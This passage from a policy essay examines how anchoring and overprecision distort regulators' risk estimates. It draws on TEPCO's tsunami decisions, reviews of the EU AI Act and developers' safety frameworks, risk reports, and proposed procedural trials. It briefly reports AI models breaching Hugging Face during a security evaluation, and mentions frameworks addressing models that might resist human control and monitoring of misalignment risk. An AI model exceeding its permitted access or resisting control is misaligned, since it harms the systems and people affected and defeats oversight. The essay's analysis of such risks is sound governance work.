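Overprecision fits better. TEPCO argued, in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, that the calculation was a trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of the source, since no tsunami had originated off Fukushima before. This argument treats the absence of such a tsunami from a few centuries of records as strong evidence that one could not happen. But the scientific doubt was real, and Japanese courts have disagreed about what it excused. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen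 for failing to prevent the accident, and in 2025 a higher court reversed the decision.

Doubt about the figure did not justify waiting for certainty. Suppose that TEPCO gave the higher estimate only a one-in-ten chance of being right, that such a wave would then come once in 500 years, and that an accident would cost 20 trillion yen, roughly the size of later official estimates. The expected loss from waiting one year was

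0.1 × 1/500 × 20 trillion yen = 4 billion yen

A seawall might have cost more than that, but TEPCO could have moved the backup generators uphill or sealed the rooms that held them while the engineers' society deliberated, and either measure might have cost no more than that amount.

Incentives seem to have mattered most. Stronger defences would have been expensive, and admitting that the plant needed them could have led to a shutdown. The body that TEPCO consulted was also not very independent. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reports that 22 of the 35 members of the committee that wrote the society's tsunami guidelines had strong ties to the nuclear industry, though the society defended the guidelines as objective. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A chapter published by the International House of Japan (2026) quotes the parliamentary inquiry's finding of a "distortion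 of risk management at TEPCO" and a US scientific panel's view that a weak safety culture contributed to the accident.

We cannot fully separate the causes, because people who stand to lose money from a conclusion often come to sincerely doubt it. But Okamura had no plant to protect, and he thought the evidence of larger tsunamis deserved attention. Sending the 16-metre figure to an independent regulator in 2008, with a deadline for interim protection, would probably have achieved more than asking Muto to consider the opposite.

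### Reviews in AI law and company policy

Most AI rules now require some form of reassessment. In this table, "both" means that revisions have tightened some parts of a rule and loosened others.

| Rule | Who reviews it | How often | Against what evidence | Direction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | European Commission | Yearly | Risk criteria in the Act, new technology | Both |
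| EU code of practice | EU AI Office | At least every two years | Emerging standards, experience | First review due by mid-2027 |
| California's definitions | State Department of Technology | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Technology, research, accepted standards | None yet |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and safety officer propose, board approves | Risk reports every 3–6 months | Model tests, some outside reviews | Both |
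| OpenAI's framework | Internal safety group advises, leadership decides | At least yearly | Model tests, incidents | Both |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company | At least yearly under Californian law | Model tests, research | Both |

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission's power to amend details such as the compute threshold lasts five years, but it is a weak sunset clause because the power renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under the code of practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties for general-purpose models, companies assess their own safety frameworks at least once a year and report to the AI Office.

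The largest revision of the Act so far was made outside this timetable. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted the late standards to be ready first. The revision therefore corrected unrealistic start dates rather than an estimate of how dangerous the systems are.

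The same regulation tightened other rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement.

The Commission had originally proposed that the high-risk duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a final date if they still were not ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 as they did in 2026.

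A California law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year on the law's definitions, taking account of views from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The largest AI developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and publish their reasons for any important change within 30 days of making it.

### Developers revising their own rules

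Anthropic has documented its revisions in unusual detail, so they offer the best chance to see how repeated review changes a company's rules. It first promised to test models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In a log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it completed one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that short deadlines led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but extending the deadline after missing it also made it easier for Anthropic to comply.

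Anthropic's revision in May 2025 raises a similar question. The company narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. It argued that theft by a few insiders added little to the risks the standard addressed. An outside body could have reviewed that argument before the change took effect, but no such review was required.

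The biggest loosening came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. In return, the company promised regular risk reports and public safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

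OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some commitments depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These changes look more like responses to competition than corrections of a mistaken estimate. Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its treatment of models that might resist human control.

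Anthropic's later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 the company gave the trust that appoints most of its directors the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring its public reports to disclose every redaction, which its previous report had already done. It also narrowed its promise to share unredacted reports, from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk are sound.

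### What the risk reports found

The scheduled reports have revealed errors. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either finding if the reports were only a formality.

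Outside reviewers disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's August report had estimated that progress had sped up by less than the factor of 2 that the threshold requires.

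That threshold shows how hard it is to define a good trigger. Anthropic counts it as met when AI's contribution to research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company clarified the definition in April, revised it again in July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

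On 10 November, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had admitted in an earlier filing that it recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. Acting on a forecast is a sensible response, because measurements of progress arrive late. But outsiders then have to trust the forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough evidence for readers to assess it.

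Later that month Anthropic delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks because its protections against misuse were not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." This is a review date with real consequences, but the public statement does not say what result would satisfy the company. Without a standard written in advance, a company under pressure to release can settle for whatever progress it has made. Anthropic has also given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models, so outsiders may at least be able to see how it decides.

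OpenAI's latest reassessment responded to events rather than following a schedule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own models during a security evaluation, and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Monitoring at that cost is a substantial tightening of safeguards, but OpenAI introduced it after the harm had occurred.

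It was less clear who at OpenAI would carry out future reviews. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The price of looking again

Reviews take up officials' time and leave companies unsure which rules will apply. A European firm that prepared early for the August 2026 deadline spent money on duties that legislators then postponed, while a firm that waited saved that money. If companies come to expect postponements, fewer will prepare next time.

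There is a simple way to think about how often to review. Suppose that each review costs *R*, including the disruption to companies, and that the yearly harm from an outdated rule starts at zero after a review and grows by *a* each year. With *T* years between reviews, the average yearly cost is

*R*/*T* + *a* × *T*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*a*). If a review costs £4 million and the harm grows by £2 million a year, the best interval is two years. If AI starts to change so fast that the harm grows four times as quickly, the best interval falls to one year, not to six months, because the reviews themselves are expensive. The formula assumes that each review fully corrects the rule. An anchored or captured review corrects less and is worth less.

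Each review is also another chance to lobby. Companies with a large stake in a rule can afford to take part every time, while charities and academics may run out of money or interest. A sunset clause makes each review matter more, because opponents can end a rule just by blocking its renewal. That can be useful when the rule is bad, but it leaves a safety rule that has worked for years without attracting notice as likely to lapse as one that has failed.

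Too many deadlines can also turn reviews into a formality. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless it reviewed them in time. With thousands of regulations to review, officials would have had to choose between hurried reviews and losing rules they still needed. The department withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect.

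## From the evidence to the design of rules

Private first estimates, scored forecasts and scheduled reviews all take up officials' time, so an agency needs a good reason to adopt them. The behavioural argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Officials who govern AI are prone to anchoring and overconfidence.
2. These errors survive inside institutions, despite colleagues, procedures and outside critics.
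3. They change decisions about AI.
4. Procedures can reduce them.
5. The benefit of the procedures exceeds their cost.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If we give each premise an 80% chance of being true and treat them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is enough to justify an hour-long procedure that might prevent a serious mistake, but not a procedure whose burden is nearly as large as its potential benefit.

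### Officials and their institutions

There is good evidence that officials anchor, but the evidence that they are overconfident is mixed, since Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. A critic might add that people who do a job for long enough stop making its typical mistakes. The newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand, provides some support for this. For decades, people in experiments ordered too close to average demand, even when running out cost them far more than having stock left over. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes newer research in which experience reduced the error.

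Cooper and Kovacic (2012) argue in *Behavioral economics* that regulators may learn less from experience than sellers do. A firm soon sees its sales and profits, but a regulator may wait years for a rule to get through the courts, and agencies seldom measure what a rule did for the public. An agency is also less likely than a firm to disappear if it keeps making mistakes.

*Should Cognitive Bias Matter to Law*, a 2014 article, raises a deeper legal objection. It argues that even flawless research on bias could not by itself justify changing the law, because someone must also show that people who depart from a model of rational choice are making a mistake and not just choosing differently. This is a good reply to anyone who calls caution a bias, but it is weak against the evidence on anchoring and calibration, because a judge does not want dice to influence a sentence, and an official who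 claims 90% confidence does not want to be right only 57% of the time.

Even if individual officials make these errors, their institutions might filter them out. US agencies have to invite public comments on most proposed rules, answer the important ones and defend the result in court. *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) reports experiments with betting markets, auctions and committees that tested when groups filter errors. Some errors shrank a great deal, some did not change and others grew. Much of the difference depended on whether the people who performed better were also more confident. If they are, those who are wrong tend to hold back; otherwise, they have as much influence as everyone else, or more. Few people have had any chance to learn how good they are at estimating the risk of an AI disaster, so confidence may be a poor guide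 on that question.

*Nudging the Nudger* (Dudley and Xie, 2020) examines how institutions strengthen or weaken five biases among regulators. One is the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A commentary on the paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that regulators' data and expertise should protect them against this, but their need for political and public support can lead them to follow public fears. Institutions also leave large errors uncorrected when there is no such pressure. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) cites a study of 40 US nuclear inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. This variation is scatter rather than a shared bias, but it shows that detailed rules and a mature safety agency do not guarantee accurate judgement.

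### From a wrong estimate to a wrong decision

The third premise, that these errors change decisions about AI, has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has shown that anchoring or overconfidence changed an AI regulator's decision. Biased estimates can also leave decisions unchanged. Irrelevant anchors, for example, changed doctors' estimates of risk but not their choice of treatment. Politics could also explain many of the decisions that observers blame on bias. Cooper and Kovacic concede that their model cannot separate the two, because a regulator who misjudges the public interest and one who wants to please politicians move towards the same policy.

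AI rules often tie a duty directly to a number, such as a compute threshold or a permitted failure rate, so a distorted number changes who has to comply. A pre-mortem might help an official who is trying to get that number right, though it will not help one who wants the wrong answer for political reasons.

### Which way the errors push

Suppose a regulator chooses a policy on a scale from 0 (no intervention) to 100. Its political overseers want visible action before the next election, and can punish the regulator with budget cuts and hostile hearings. In Cooper and Kovacic's model, the regulator chooses a weighted average:

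chosen policy = [θ × best policy + (1 − θ) × φ × overseers' policy] / [θ + (1 − θ) × φ]

where θ is the weight the regulator gives to the public's long-run interests and φ is the overseers' power over the regulator. If the best policy is 20, the overseers want 80, θ is 0.5 and φ is 1, the regulator chooses 50. Now suppose that bias makes the regulator think the best policy is 30. It will choose 55, which is closer to the overseers' wishes, although it is no keener to please them than before.

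The drift towards the overseers arises because Cooper and Kovacic assume that bias moves the regulator's preferred policy towards what the overseers want. They admit that this "risks converting our model into a tautology". If bias had moved the regulator's preferred policy from 20 to 10, the same formula would give 45. They defend the assumption as realistic because short-sighted people favour quick and visible action. But they accept that status quo bias has no fixed direction in theory, and that nobody can predict how a regulator with several biases will behave.

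Overseers sometimes want less intervention. France and Germany, for example, wanted a higher compute threshold, which would have covered fewer models. A regulator that drifted towards their position would have intervened less.

Writers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, infer that biased regulators intervene too much. Cooper (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, argues that regulators overreact to recent events, blame companies too readily after an accident and expect too much of their own initiatives. He also describes a possible anchor in how the head of an agency first hears about an issue, which is usually from staff or politicians who want action. Their request may affect how the head interprets later information. Smith and Zywicki, in a Mercatus paper on the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argue that people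 who justify regulation by pointing to consumers' biases overestimate what regulators can do.

Writers on AI risk have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same research. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, warn that people who judge by what comes to mind will underestimate the danger of human extinction, because nobody can remember such an event. They also cite an experiment in which people would spend about $80 to save 2,000 birds and only $88 to save 200,000. Someone equally insensitive to the number of human deaths would spend far too little to prevent the largest disasters.

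Cooper's claim about recent events and the warning about extinction both rely on the availability heuristic. Both could be true, because officials might overreact to the last accident and neglect disasters that have never happened. The heuristic favours more regulation of some risks and less of others.

Anchoring can bias a decision in either direction, because an anchor can be too high or too low. Cooper's agency head starts with a request for action, but an AI regulator often starts with a developer's own risk report, which would pull her estimate towards the developer's. Davies and Roy-Stang accept that anchoring could lead developers to give safety measures too much priority or too little.

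Overestimation can also make decisions too lax or too strict. A developer that overrates its control over a model will take too few precautions, and a regulator that overrates its ability to write good rules may write too many. The direction in which overprecision pushes decisions depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How large a safety margin to leave

Suppose a regulator is deciding how many hours of expert attack a safeguard must withstand. It expects the most determined attackers to spend about 100 hours, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 hours. Each hour by which the requirement falls short causes society a loss of nine units, while each hour beyond what turns out to be necessary causes a loss of one unit in wasted work for the developer.

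Adding an hour to the requirement is worthwhile as long as nine times the chance that the requirement is too low exceeds the chance that it is already high enough. The two sides are equal when the chance that the requirement is high enough is

9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

so the best requirement is at the 90th percentile, which on a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. That gives 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 hours, and the regulator expects the requirement to prove too low 10% of the time.

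Now suppose the regulator is overprecise and the true standard deviation is 40. Then 126 hours is only 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the requirement will be too low 26% of the time. The requirement should have been about 151 hours. The mistake raises the expected cost by roughly a quarter, even though the regulator's central estimate was correct.

The same overprecision leads to rules that are too strict if the costs are reversed, and makes no difference if they are equal.

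| Cost of an hour too few, against an hour too many | Requirement an overprecise regulator sets | Best requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 126 hours | 151 hours | Too lax |
| 1 to 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours | No error |
| 1 to 9 | 74 hours | 49 hours | Too strict |

The formula comes from research on the newsvendor problem, and *The overconfident newsvendor* (2017) derives the same pattern for stock orders. Overconfident sellers order too little of a product with a high profit margin, where running out is the more expensive mistake, and too much of one with a low margin. The prediction has some experimental support. *Overconfidence in newsvendor orders* (2013) found that overprecision explained almost a third of people's ordering mistakes, and that a technique for reducing it also made orders less biased in a randomly assigned group. In *Thinking orientation and overconfidence*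 (2024), 142 students and practitioners placed 50 orders for an imaginary product whose shortages cost five times as much as surpluses, and the less overconfident participants did better. They were not setting safety rules, however, and they knew the costs and typical demand, whereas an AI regulator would have to guess the equivalent figures.

If the worst AI harms are much worse than the harm from delay, overprecision will make rules too lax, as writers on AI risk fear. But someone who thinks that strict rules would do more harm, perhaps by delaying medical advances, could use the same formula to argue that overprecise regulators are too strict.

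### How much of the effect survives in government

A procedure that works in a published experiment may achieve much less in a government office. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines this problem for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without banning any option or changing the financial incentives much. It compares 26 trials from academic papers with 126 trials by two "nudge units" that work with US government agencies. The government trials covered 23 million people and included a simpler email encouraging members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan.

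| | Academic papers | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The average effect of nudges in the government trials was about a sixth of the published average. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, estimating that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published. Small samples made this bias worse, because a small trial usually reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges, since the academic ones more often involved methods such as personal contact. Academics also overestimated the effect in the government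 trials. Their median forecast was an increase of 4 points, while people who ran nudges for a living expected 1.95.

Writing reasons against last year's performance rating reduced anchoring by 47% among British public employees. If that effect also shrank to a sixth, the reduction would be about 8%. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that the academic nudges would have averaged 3.9 points without selective publication, and shrinking the anchoring remedy in the same proportion gives a reduction of about 21%. These are rough illustrations and not forecasts, because the nudges targeted citizens and not officials, but an agency that adopts the remedy will probably see a reduction smaller than 47%.

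Small effects can still be worth having when the changes that produce them cost little. DellaVigna and Linos note that sending a better letter usually costs almost nothing extra. Much the same is true of hiding a number on a form for half an hour.

There is also one good example of a procedure that changed a real regulator's work. Ho ran a randomised trial with the food safety inspectors of King County, which includes Seattle. Half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting premises with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored each place separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time. Across more than 28,000 solo inspections, the peer review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the other inspectors, and their scores seemed to vary less between inspectors. The county made the practice permanent.

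The trial shows that a regulator can randomly assign a review procedure to its own staff and measure the effect on their daily work. It did not test anchoring or overconfidence. More recorded violations also do not prove greater accuracy, since the inspectors may have become stricter than the code requires.

Good evidence may not be enough to get a procedure adopted. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 73 trials of nudges in 30 US cities and found that the cities adopted the nudge in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of adoption. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a communication the city already sent out. An AI agency would therefore do better to add a box to an existing assessment form than to create a new procedure.

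### When two errors cancel

Correcting a bias can make a decision worse. Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, points out that biases may offset each other, so even an agency that corrects every bias it knows about may end up worse off if others remain.

In the safety margin example, the overprecise regulator set a requirement of 126 hours when it needed 151. Suppose an old rule had also anchored its central estimate at 125 hours instead of 100. The regulator would then add its 26-hour margin and reach the correct requirement of 151. If a reformer removed the anchor but not the overprecision, the requirement would fall back to 126 hours, and the chance that it is too low would rise from 10% to 26%.

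This objection is strongest against remedies that push estimates in a chosen direction. It is weaker if the agency measures accuracy, because the agency can then see its forecasts get worse when a correction upsets a lucky balance between errors. Agencies should also address the central estimate and the range together. In the example, if the regulator hid the old rule and also learned from its past forecasts that its ranges were half as wide as they should be, it would set a requirement of 151 hours for the right reasons.

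Besharov adds that when correcting biases takes a lot of resources, leaving some of them alone may be the best choice. The resources needed vary greatly between procedures. King County's inspectors spent a fifth of their working week on paired visits, with two people doing one person's job. If a visit took a pair as long as it would take one inspector, this reduced each inspector's output by about a tenth during the programme.

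### Five designs compared

| Design | Evidence | Cost | Main risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first estimates | Fairly strong, though not from AI regulators | About half an hour for each panel member | Someone leaks the proposed figure, or picks members whose views are already known |
| Recorded ranges and scored forecasts | Fairly strong for short-term questions, very weak for rare disasters | A few hours a month, plus staff to score the answers | Officials choose easy questions, or opponents quote a wide range as proof of ignorance |
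| Reasons against the inherited number | Moderate, but the best results came from prompts that hinted at the answer | Minutes | Whoever chooses the direction of the reasons can steer the result |
| Outside review | Mostly case histories | Weeks of expert time, and delay | The agency or industry chooses friendly reviewers |
| Compulsory insurance | Theory, and mixed results in other industries | Premiums, and a new law | Insurers charge too little, or developers tick boxes |

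Independent first estimates are the best place to start, because they require few resources, suit numerical thresholds and do not favour stricter or looser rules. Agencies should also record a range with each estimate, because an agency that keeps only its central estimates cannot discover that it is overprecise.

Asking for reasons against an inherited number requires more careful wording. Behavioral Scientist's *Why Governments Need to Nudge Themselves* suggests asking officials whether they would still trust a study if its findings had pointed the other way. An AI version would ask reviewers who accept a developer's test showing a 2% failure rate whether they would have accepted the same test if it had shown 20%. The question is about the quality of the evidence, so it does not push reviewers towards a higher or lower number. Nobody seems to have tested this question on regulators.

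For review within an agency, Cooper and Kovacic propose a "B-Team" of staff who argue the other side of a case. This resembles the devil's advocate, which did worse than sincere dissent in experiments. They also describe an FTC practice that looks more promising, in which the agency's economists make a recommendation separately from the lawyers handling the case. The economists are not assigned to disagree, so they will do so only when they mean it. Cooper and Kovacic warn that the benefit fades if the economists report to the lawyers. An AI agency could likewise have its technical evaluators and legal staff make separate recommendations.

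Outside review suits the few decisions that justify its cost, and it too can be tested in randomised experiments. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a three-year field experiment in which 336 scientific experts agreed to comment on US patent applications.

Insurance works differently, because it gives part of the judgement to someone who will lose money by being wrong. Suppose a developer believes that it has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and an insurer puts the chance at 1%. The insurer will charge at least $100 million a year for full cover, ten times the annual loss the developer expects. The developer then has to pay, or produce better evidence or safeguards. Insurance also matters when a developer could never pay for the damage it might cause, since it then has a reason to ignore part of the risk even if it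 estimates the risk perfectly.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout argues that compulsory insurance is worthwhile only if the insurer's checks and conditions reduce harm by more than the cover increases it. Insurers in some industries have paid for safety research and enforced safety codes. Others have underpriced cover to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability through token compliance. For AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement under which one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, covers a few large developers against catastrophic losses. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. This rule is sensible because such an insurer might adopt its owner's optimism.

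An independent insurer could still anchor on the developer's risk report, and it would have few past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium. No insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that destroyed the economy. Insurance could therefore limit developers' overconfidence about large but survivable losses, but it would not directly correct the regulator's own errors.

### A trial an AI regulator could run

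An agency could test independent first estimates in its ordinary work. Suppose it reviews 60 files in which developers report how often their safeguards fail, and it plans to commission its own test of each safeguard. Twenty reviewers, perhaps from several agencies, each assess 12 files, so four people assess each file.

For each file, the agency randomly assigns two of the four reviewers to the usual procedure, in which they see the developer's failure rate from the start. The other two read the same evidence with that rate hidden and write an estimate and an 80% range. They then see the developer's rate and may revise both. All four reviewers submit a final estimate and range before the agency's test results arrive. The trial involves no deception, because every reviewer sees the developer's real rate before giving a final answer.

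The main measure would be how far the final estimates fall from the test results. This matters more than whether reviewers move away from the developer's figure, since the developer may be right. Reviewers who see the figure first may stay closer to it than other reviewers do. If they are also less accurate, they have given it too much weight, but if they are more accurate, the agency should go on showing it first. The agency should also record how often the 80% ranges contain the test result and how long each review takes.

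The trial would produce 240 final estimates, 120 from each procedure. If these were independent, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit one-sixth that size would take more than 4,000 estimates from each procedure, far more than one agency could collect. A null result would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Agencies in several countries could use the same form and pool their results. They should avoid adding more versions of the procedure, which would leave fewer reviewers for each.

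Before the trial begins, the agency should state publicly what result would lead it to adopt the procedure. For example, it might promise to adopt the procedure if the average error falls by at least 10% and reviews take no more than an hour longer. It should also promise to publish the trial's result whatever it is, because otherwise other agencies will hear mainly about the trials that worked.
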